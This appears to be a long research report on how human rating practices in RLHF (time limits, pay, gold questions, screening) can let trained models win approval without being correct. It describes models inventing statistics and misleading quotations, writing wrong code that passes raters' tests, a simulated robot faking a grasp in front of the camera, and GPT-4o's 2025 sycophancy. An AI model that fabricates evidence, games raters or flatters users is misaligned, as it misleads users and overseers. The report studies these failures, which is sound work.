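Before training, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes nonsense or supported the other answer. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence fitted the argument. In one case the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a rater who looked up the quotation would find it. Its arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and its errors of cause and effect became less obvious.

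Training made wrong programs harder for raters to catch with their usual methods. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, although the model had never seen those tests during training. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's own tests and the starting model's program passed 58.3%, but the rater recognized only the starting model's program as wrong.

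That rater could see the mistake in the starting model's program because the code had a clear structure. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. These programs also had fewer of the errors raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters' usual shortcuts were reasonable for the starting model's programs but stopped working on programs from the model trained to pass simple tests.

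Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, an automatic detector that checks the model's internal activations for signs of a bad answer. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. A method that detects planted misbehavior may therefore miss misleading answers that arise from training on a flawed reward.

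### The passage that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They dispute that this experiment shows how far models trained with ordinary RLHF act on that incentive. They noticed the problem while trying to build on the work, when each model they trained gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. The starting model supplied with the original code already chose "B" 88.5% of the time.

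The training code turned out to cut each passage after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, less than the average passage, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not this much. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether each question could still be answered from the shortened one. It judged that about 86–88% could not. These are an AI model's estimates, though GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full text.

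The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but not the passage, so they could score whether an argument sounded right but could not check it against the text. A policy that cannot find the answer can therefore do little to raise its reward except make its arguments sound better. A policy that always chooses the same letter will be right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly split, which fits the flat accuracy that Wen and colleagues reported.

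Wen and colleagues' control model complicates this explanation, because it was rewarded for correct answers and did improve. If it read the same shortened passages, it must have found some correct answers from other clues, such as the wording of the options. Rewarding correctness could then improve a model even on shortened text, though less than it could with the whole passage.

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the model with the general reward model. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the predicted reward rose and accuracy slipped. Then they gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in long texts, and had the policy reason before it chose an answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

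An appendix to the critique instead gives the rise as 36% to 70%. The starting score is below the 50% that guessing between two options would give, perhaps because some responses ended before reaching an answer, which happened early in training. Either way, the final accuracy is far above 50%.

The corrected run also added a safeguard against made-up quotations, which had been among the original model's main tricks. The new prompts described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether it matches the story exactly, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this safeguard, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the full passage.

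A further run kept the newer model and the new prompts but brought back the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, had already disappeared. But people can become easier to mislead while accuracy stays flat, as Wen and colleagues found. The run does show that access to the passage accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

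### What Wen and colleagues answered

The version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025 ends with a reply from Wen and colleagues. They describe their experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They write that they designed the reward to be flawed but did not design the models to deceive people. They had neither instructed the models to deceive nor rewarded deception directly. They also say that the reward models' flaws differ enough from those of real raters that the effect on people counts as unintended.

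The researchers defend the realism of their setup by arguing that common training software also shortens texts, and that companies outside the leading AI laboratories may be unable to afford training on long ones. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person who has too little time to check a long article. They acknowledge that intention is a matter of degree and that others may disagree about what counts as intentional.

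The argument about limited time is partly convincing. The Mechanical Turk study assumed a slow reading speed of 200 words a minute. At that speed, a passage of 5,000 tokens takes nearly twenty minutes, so a rater with three minutes could read about a sixth of it. But a rater can at least look up a quotation, unlike a reward model without the passage. The argument also applies poorly to the task-specific reward model, which learned from people who had no time limit. According to Chandna and colleagues, some of those people also had help, including a tool that verified quotations.

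The original paper says that the researchers used a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts this with earlier work that had planted bad behavior on purpose. It does not describe a model organism. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions the missing information. This is slightly unfair, because a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, so a careful reader could have noticed. But the paper doesn't discuss the omission or mention that the code shortened the passages.

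### What is left of the result

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their critique does not contradict its measurements of what people approved. Screened and motivated raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The flawed reward did not guarantee this result, because the readers could see the whole passage and the programmers wrote their own tests.

The claim that ordinary RLHF leaves accuracy flat while approval rises has held up much less well. In the only setting that Chandna and colleagues retrained, accuracy rose by more than 20 points once the policy and the reward model had access to the text. This fits the earlier theory that optimization favors the truth when sound answers can score higher than polished wrong ones. The original increases in false approval are not good estimates for a well-run training process.

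The corrected run does not show how convincing the remaining errors were. Suppose the false approval rate had again risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, while accuracy improved from 49% to 72%. The share of all answers that were wrong and approved would have fallen from about 24% to 20%. The model would have misled people less often, although each mistake would have been harder to catch. Only a new human study could show whether that happened.

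The original result looks strongest in programming, though that experiment has problems too. The experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. They did not retrain this model, and in the forum version they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Unlike the reading rewards, the programming reward also contained information about whether a program worked. But the researchers wrote that reward as a rule to imitate raters, so the experiment shows what can happen when training exploits a known habit of raters, not how often training on real ratings discovers such a habit. The reading result with the task-specific reward model has not been repeated either, and it has the same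 missing-passage problem.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF in conversations about products for sale. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted became more common. In a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, by 4.1%. This supports the idea that training can raise satisfaction while reducing honesty. Unlike the false approval rate, these results do not measure whether people accepted particular false claims.

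### The experiment that would test the checks

Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics varied the time limit, the pay or the gold questions, so their work cannot show whether these practices cause the problem. None of the three rewards was based on ratings made under these practices. The people who supplied data for the task-specific reward model had no time limit, the general reward model was trained on data from visitors to a public website, and the programming reward was a rule. The three-minute and ten-minute limits applied only when raters judged the finished models. A short limit may have made the raters easier to mislead, but it did not affect what the reading models learned.

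*RLHS* (2025) comes closer, because it compares models trained on feedback collected in different ways. One model learned from immediate feedback and the other from hindsight feedback, which takes later consequences into account. In the human study, each shopping scenario had 20 participants, ten for each model. They talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. They could later keep or return the item, which provided a measure of regret. The researchers expected satisfaction with the first model to drop once people learned how their purchase had turned out. The study shows that it is possible to vary how feedback is collected and test the resulting models on people. But it concerns customers who experience the results of their decisions, whereas a paid rater who approves a wrong answer usually never learns that it was wrong.

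The same approach could test the effect of the time limit. Researchers would randomly assign raters to three or twenty minutes per item, at the same hourly pay, and have both groups judge the same answers from one starting model. They would train a reward model on each group's labels, then train a policy against each reward model, stopping each policy's training at the same distance from the starting model. The raters, reward models and policies would all have the full passage.

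A new group of raters would then judge both policies, some with three minutes and some with twenty. If the policy trained on three-minute labels misled raters more often than the other with the same judging time, the time limit would have affected what the model learned. If both policies misled raters more often in three minutes than in twenty, the limit would have made the raters' final judgments worse. Wen and colleagues used a single limit for each task, so their results combine the two effects.

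Pay and gold questions could vary in the same way. Annotators would earn either a fixed amount per item or an hourly wage. They would get either a fixed set of easy gold questions or new ones drawn from the current policy's answers, with correct answers supplied by an expert. Testing every combination with the two time limits takes eight groups. Labeling and training should run for at least two rounds, since a fixed gold set might still work well in the first, before the policy has changed much.

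The three-minute labels would probably contain more errors of every kind, so a difference between the policies might only reflect noisier data. The design needs another control to rule this out. The researchers could randomly reverse enough of the twenty-minute labels to match the error rate of the three-minute ones. If the policy trained on the real three-minute labels still misled more people than one trained on these altered labels, the cause would be the errors that hurried raters share.

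Such an experiment would be much larger than the existing ones. Researchers would need about 390 wrong answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approval from 50% to 60%. Wen and colleagues based their rates on roughly 100 questions. A policy that is right 72% of the time would have to answer about 1,400 questions to produce 390 wrong answers. Collecting 8,525 training labels, as many as the task-specific reward model used, would take about 430 hours at three minutes per label, or 2,800 hours at twenty minutes. Wen and colleagues' whole human study took 150 hours. Collecting fewer labels would save money only up to a point, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models learn almost nothing from too few comparisons.

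If false approval rose by the same amount in all eight groups, the cause would more likely be the limits of what people can recognize than how buyers pay and check them. If it rose only among hurried raters, or only with fixed gold questions, that would point to that practice as the cause. If it did not rise in any group once everyone had the full passage, the doubts that Chandna and colleagues raised using reward models would apply to people too.

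## How rating work is run today according to documents, surveys and workers

An experiment on time limits, pay and gold questions would have little practical value if developers no longer used them. No company publishes a full account of how it runs its rating work, so outsiders rely on research papers, leaked instructions, a union survey and a few anonymous workers.

### Screening for agreement with researchers

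The papers are the best source on screening and agreement because developers collected the figures themselves. But the papers are selective, and the most detailed ones are several years old.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI's labelers and researchers chose the same summary from a pair about 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from 65% to 85%, depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison. When three labelers judged the same pair, taking their most common choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

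That gain allows a rough check for shared errors. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, as would be expected if each were right 84% of the time and their errors were independent. A labeler who is right 82% of the time would then match a researcher in 72% of cases, and the majority of three such labelers would match in 78%. The measured rate was 77%, so there is little sign of errors that labelers share but researchers do not. This comparison cannot detect errors that both groups share, because those would count as agreement.

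OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a screening test measured whether candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers as the researchers did. Labelers who passed agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group hired without the test agreed 77.3% of the time. The screened group was therefore no more uniform, though OpenAI had designed the test mainly to find people who notice harmful text.

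The InstructGPT researchers also trained reward models on some labelers and tested them on others. The models predicted the new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. Most of what a reward model learns from one group therefore applies to the next. This is good if the labelers share a preference for better answers, but a shared preference for polish would carry over just as well.

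When OpenAI collected the training data, it asked labelers to put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Even a labeler who followed the training instructions perfectly might therefore have chosen a more helpful answer over a more truthful one.

Anthropic did less screening. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers spot-checked how well crowdworkers wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They later measured their own agreement with the crowdworkers at about 63%.

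In "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022), Anthropic reports that it told crowdworkers "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. This is about as close as a developer's paper comes to describing a blind spot in its ratings. The paper doesn't give a figure for how often this happened, and better instructions might have fixed the problem.

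Screening became stricter in research projects in 2023. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, candidates judged ten examples and had to match the in-house raters more than 85% of the time. The researchers left out examples that were too easy, but they also kept only those on which all four in-house raters agreed, which tends to exclude errors that some experts miss. *BeaverTails* describes 70 full-time crowdworkers who had to score at least 90% on a test based on the researchers' answers. Over two months, agreement in quality control rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Some of the increase came from clearer criteria, and it shows that raters can learn a research team's standards, whatever those are.

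In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the researchers inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They did not aim for 100%, partly because of the cost and partly because doing so might add their own biases to the data. At a 90% threshold, a batch can pass even if raters consistently miss a rare kind of error. For example, if polished wrong answers made up 1% of a batch and the raters approved every one, the batch would still pass as long as the raters matched the researchers on about 91% of the rest.

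By 2024 the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) could list agreement between annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening.

### How Nvidia reached an agreement score of 0.89

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of how rating work is run. It describes more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed most of the annotators, and the translation company Translated managed those who judged answers in languages other than English. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. All annotators were allowed to search the internet but not to use AI language models.

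Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Nvidia kept the three ratings that were closest together and discarded the others as outliers. If those three differed by more than two points, it dropped the pair. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this high score partly to the filtering.

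Their rule almost guarantees some agreement. Among five ratings, at least three must be on the same side of zero, and two ratings on the same side cannot differ by more than two points, so an item with five ratings can never fail the test for disagreement, even if all five people clicked at random. Items with three or four ratings can fail. The recruitment standards and other quality controls may well have kept out people who click at random, but the 0.89 is weak evidence that they did.

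The rule can also discard ratings from annotators who noticed a problem. Suppose the second answer is polished but wrong. Three annotators rate the pair +2, +2 and +1, while two others find the error and rate it −3. Nvidia's procedure would discard the two −3 ratings and round the average of the other three to +2, a clear preference for the wrong answer. The average of all five is −0.2, which rounds to a tie, and Nvidia did not use ties to train its reward models. If the two dissenters had been careless, discarding their ratings would have improved the label. Wang and colleagues do not report whether careless or careful dissenters were more common.

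### Rechecking Anthropic's labels

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, went back to Anthropic's public dataset and asked eight high-scoring reward models which answer in each pair was better. They then counted how many agreed with the original crowdworker:

| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
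|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the reward models disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels. A model can disagree with a correct label, so Yeh and colleagues had three people examine 40 pairs from each row. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

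In the first row, the researchers looked for causes where a majority of the new annotators had overruled the original label. They attributed 64% of these cases to plain mistakes. In one case, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The crowdworker chose an answer that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Careless work would explain that choice, and a gold question could catch it. But even if the new annotators had overruled every label in the first row, plain mistakes there would be only about 4.6% of the dataset.

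Many of the other problems came from the form of the question. When the annotators judged both answers bad, it was usually because both gave harmful advice (39%) or both contained false or irrelevant content (36%). A crowdworker who has to pick one anyway may choose at random or rely on a minor detail. Random choices average out, but a shared preference for the more confident tone would not. An option to reject both answers would help, and Nvidia's annotators had one.

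When the three annotators disagreed, the main causes were different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions of taste (28%). Plain mistakes caused 2% of the disagreements.

The researchers then reversed the labels in the first row and removed many of the pairs in which both answers were probably bad. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o on 100 prompts, a model trained on the cleaned data beat or tied one trained on the original data 77% of the time.

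None of this measures blind spots. If people and reward models both prefer a false answer because it sounds good, all eight reward models agree with the label and the pair ends up in the last row, where it looks most reliable. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may not match what people prefer. Their study is good evidence that lightly checked data contained ordinary mistakes, but developers can learn little from it about the mistakes that careful raters would repeat.

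### The rules of Project Lily

Recent practice inside the large AI companies is mostly known through leaks. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on instruction guides, internal messages and the rating system that OpenAI's contractors use. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each one, they summarize what the user wants, then rate and criticize several possible replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

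According to one guide, an excellent reply should reflect the user's intent, give "helpful and accurate assistance", and be clear, natural and appropriately warm. However, Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, adds that the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Its writer infers that at least one other team probably checks facts.

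If so, dividing the work this way could make sense, since judging tone and checking facts require different skills. But a reply with a subtle false claim can deserve a high rating for style, so when OpenAI combines the ratings, it would need to give accuracy enough weight to offset that. Neither article describes how OpenAI uses the ratings in training.

The guides are also evidence that developers don't passively train on whatever raters like. Contractors are there partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as a person. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, another summary of the investigation, adds that the guides discourage emojis and "AI-speak", and that reviewers score each reply from one to seven. A developer can therefore instruct raters to mark down behavior that raters like but it doesn't want to reinforce, although, as with programmatic gold,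 somebody has to notice the problem first.

Leaked instructions are strong evidence of what a company asks contractors to do, but they don't show whether contractors follow them. One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other.

### Dismissed for using AI

A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. One contractor called it "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. Mercor, a company that recruits such contractors, confirmed that it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

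Some contractors review the work of others, using a document that lists repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work among the warning signs of AI use. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern and may not use automated AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. They also must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because the contractor could then hide it more easily next time. Buyers used to hide gold questions from workers for the same reason.

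Contractors who paste answers from a chatbot are a new kind of careless worker, and in one respect they are worse for the buyer than those who guess. An agreement check can catch guessing, but three raters who copy the same chatbot agree perfectly, including on its mistakes. Banning AI therefore makes sense to keep errors independent, although it also denies careful raters a tool that might help them find a mistake. It is unclear from Cox's report how common this copying is, because nobody knows how many contractors escape notice.

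Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. If the account is true, the usual checks did not always stop this. A few such raters should do limited damage, though, because reward models withstand random errors well.

### When slow work goes unpaid

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI companies and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The sample also includes search raters and content moderators. The percentages describe these 160 people and should not be generalized to the whole industry.

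Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks at least occasionally for this reason. Only 14% found the standards for keeping their job completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, usually without pay.

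Several workers described losing pay when they exceeded a task's time limit. A worker for the vendor Telus said that a video might last three hours but raters were allowed five minutes to check it, and someone who spent ten minutes would be paid for five. A former worker for Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, said that on some projects a task expired at the maximum time and paid nothing.

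These rules change what hourly pay means. Take a nominal wage of $14 an hour and a five-minute allowance, and suppose a rater always spends the same time on each item. The real hourly earnings are:

| Payment rule | 3 minutes per item | 5 minutes per item | 10 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of $1.17 per item | $23.33 | $14 | $7 |
| Hourly, paid up to the allowance | $14 | $14 | $7 |
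| Hourly, nothing for late items | $14 | $14 | $0 |
| Hourly, without a cap | $14 | $14 | $14 |

A capped hourly wage improves on per-item pay because raters gain nothing by rushing to finish an item in under five minutes. Past five minutes, it penalizes thorough work at least as much as per-item pay does. If a rater needs ten minutes to find an omitted sentence, only the last rule pays for all ten.

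A communications expert whom the news site Bianet calls Victoria described similar rules in October 2026. She had worked on a project for a leading AI laboratory through a recruiting platform. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her paid time fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. The scoring criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions. This is one anonymous account, but it matches what workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about other projects a year earlier.

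None of these workers could see what happened to the models. Their accounts make it plausible that time pressure causes raters to miss errors in paid training work, as it may have in experiments, but they do not show how many errors went uncaught or whether any model learned from them.

### Questions outside a rater's field

In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who evaluated Google's Gemini models for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Under the old guidelines, a contractor without "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or mathematics was supposed to skip the item. Under the new guidelines, contractors were told not to skip prompts that needed specialized knowledge, and instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the expertise. One contractor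 asked whether the purpose of skipping had been to pass the item to someone better.

A rater who knows no medicine can still judge whether a medical answer is well organized. But if the score goes into the data without a note that the rater judged only the organization, a well-organized false answer looks approved.

Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that in aggregate they help it measure how well its systems work. If that is right, these ratings did not directly train Gemini, so the case is not an example of a model learning from uninformed approval. The ratings could still have an indirect effect if Google used them to choose between versions of a model, which it did not rule out.

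### What survives hourly pay and credentials

Some rating work now pays much better than it did. Fortune (2023) reported that contractors rating Google's chatbot Bard earned as little as $14 an hour, with minimal training and no specific expertise. A Project Lily reviewer reported earning more than $50 an hour. Nieman Lab describes journalists whom Outlier pays by the hour for work that includes grading factual accuracy. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. But the median wage in the 2025 survey was only $15 an hour.

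Per-item pay has declined the most, but cheap academic evaluations still use it. For example, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.01 per comparison and took the majority vote of three. To earn $10 an hour at that rate, a worker would have had to compare a pair of answers every 3.6 seconds.

Time limits may become more important when raters are paid by the hour rather than per item, because slow work then costs the buyer more. This gives the buyer a reason to set an upper limit even for experts, as Victoria's client did.

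Companies also still seem to use gold questions, under other names. A Telus worker said that the company rated workers each week using quality-control tasks but did not train them for complicated ones. A GlobalLogic worker said that raters had to be 97% accurate, but that their guidance did not cover the range of AI answers they had to rate. Neither account covers who wrote the correct answers or whether the control tasks came from the current model, although these details matter more than the required accuracy.

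Hiring experts doesn't ensure that the right expert sees each answer. A worker with a doctorate told the survey's organizers that the company recruited specialists in areas of biology and then gave nearly everyone the same tasks, whatever their qualifications. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that someone without it had marked down their work. The worker, whose side of the story is the only one known, said the managers preferred not to deal with appeals and advised submitting more good work to raise the average.

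## Cases in which trained models learned what raters rewarded

Raters rarely find out how their ratings affected a model, but in four well-documented cases, developers or outsiders described both whose approval counted and how the model behaved as a result. Two cases are from 2017 and 2019, when OpenAI was developing the method on simulated robots and on language models far weaker than today's. Contractors and freelancers did most of the rating. The other two are from April 2025, and the raters were ChatGPT users and volunteers on a voting site. These raters were unpaid and weren't given gold questions, so the 2025 cases can show that models were optimized for human approval, but not that checks on paid work failed.

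### A robot hand in front of the camera

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by having people compare pairs of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have a grip.

OpenAI does not say who judged the grasping robot or how the researchers noticed the trick. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes other tasks from the same project. Contractors rated most of the standard tasks, and the researchers rated new behaviors such as backflips. The contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per comparison. They had instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip, and they could answer "tie"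 or "can't tell". A careful rater who followed those instructions could easily have approved the false grasp.

The paper describes no gold questions. It allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show. If the reward model would otherwise expect the first clip to win with probability $q$, the assumption changes this to

$$0.9\,q + 0.05$$

The formula assumes careless workers, whose errors are unrelated to the item. If a misleading camera angle leads 95% of raters to choose the false grasp, the formula treats their choice as the strongest preference it can represent.

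Gold questions made from early clips would probably not have helped, because a robot that still moves at random seldom fakes a grasp. A clip of a faked grasp could have worked, with the answer taken from the simulator's record of the hand's and object's positions. But the researchers would have needed to know about the trick first, and raters who failed the question could not have done better with the same view. An agreement check would also have failed because every rater saw the same picture, though it could have worked if different raters had watched from different angles.

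OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Monitoring the raters more closely would not have helped, because they needed a better view.

Another failure in the project came from training the reward model only on comparisons made at the start of training. A program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The labels in that test were accurate because they came from a program that knew the true reward. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented the problem. With the grasping robot, raters making new comparisons from the same camera would have kept approving the false grasp.

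Shared habits among raters can also help the trained model. In the racing game Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, although the game gives points only for passing. The policy trained on their choices did better than one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's score.

### Summaries that copied the source

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Freelancers working through Scale AI chose the best of four summaries. After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

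A majority of three labelers preferred the model's summary to one written by a person for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. This worried the researchers, who did not believe the model was that good. The even simpler method of copying the first three sentences beat the human summaries for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles, and it beat the trained model slightly more often than not.

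Ziegler and colleagues explain the copying in two ways. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. They checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19, and the inaccurate summaries often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. Labelers who favored copied text were therefore usually favoring true summaries over false ones.

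This does not explain why the labelers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries. The researchers suspect that some labelers used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. That fits the incentive to check just enough to pass, but nobody observed how the labelers worked. Some of the preference may also have been reasonable. In one example, the human summary says that a solar plane is "stuck in China", while the copied one explains that bad weather turned an overnight stop into a stay of two and a half weeks.

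Unlike the robot's raters, these labelers faced gold questions. Scale AI had trusted labelers judge summaries from the untrained model and kept the items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these into the freelancers' work and removed people who did badly on them. The test items looked like the rest at first, but as training changed the model, its summaries became distinguishable from the test items, which still came from the untrained model. A fixed test like this could catch people who guessed but could not measure how labelers judged the trained model's summaries.

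New gold questions could have revealed the habit if they had paired a good paraphrase with copied sentences that missed the point. The researchers would have had to write the answers themselves, because the trusted labelers might have shared the freelancers' preference. They would also have had to decide how much copying mattered and tell the labelers.

An agreement check among the freelancers would probably have reinforced the habit. Five different labelers answered 5% of the items so that the researchers could measure agreement, and two researchers later judged 100 of those items. If everyone applies one standard and guesses when unsure, two people who apply it with probabilities $a$ and $b$ choose the same one of four options with probability

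$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,a\,b$$

The agreement within each group gives $a$ and $b$, and these predict the agreement between the groups. The sentiment task, in which people chose the happiest continuation of a story, provides a comparison:

| Who chose the same option | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
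| Prediction for a researcher and a labeler | 47% | 53% |

On sentiment, the labelers seem to have applied the same standard as the researchers, with more random error. On summaries, they agreed with one another more than with the researchers, and the 38% is about 15 points below the prediction, a gap roughly three times the stated margin of error. This suggests that the labelers shared their own standard, which a majority vote would have strengthened. The evidence is limited because the calculation is crude and the 100 items came from the untrained model, before copying became dominant.

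Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect and penalize the behavior partly because they collected labels continuously during training. By the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues also warn against evaluating a model with the same pool of people who trained it, because high approval would show only that the model has learned to satisfy that pool.

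OpenAI changed the rating process for its next summarization study, in 2020. A forum summary, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes a large effort to improve data quality, in which a few contractors worked at a flat rate. Labelers then agreed with researchers at least as often as researchers agreed with each other, which had been far from true in 2019. Too much changed at once to credit pay alone, but the 2019 labelers' standard was evidently not an unavoidable limit of human judgment.

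A separate accident in the 2019 project shows that accurate ratings are not enough either. A programming error reversed the reward during the sentiment task. Labelers followed instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else. The labelers could not stop the training, and the researchers, who were asleep, noticed only after the run had finished.

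### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

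This is plausible, and it matches the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe mathematically. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, and its account does not compare the update with a version that lacked the new reward or describe what made up the main signal. If that signal relied on paid ratings, the case would count partly in favor of such ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. These users' approval was weak evidence of quality, because the model had just been trained on the same kind of approval. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this problem six years earlier.

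OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went with the favorable test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. At the time, it had no launch test for sycophancy, and it reviewed general behavior less formally than safety risks.

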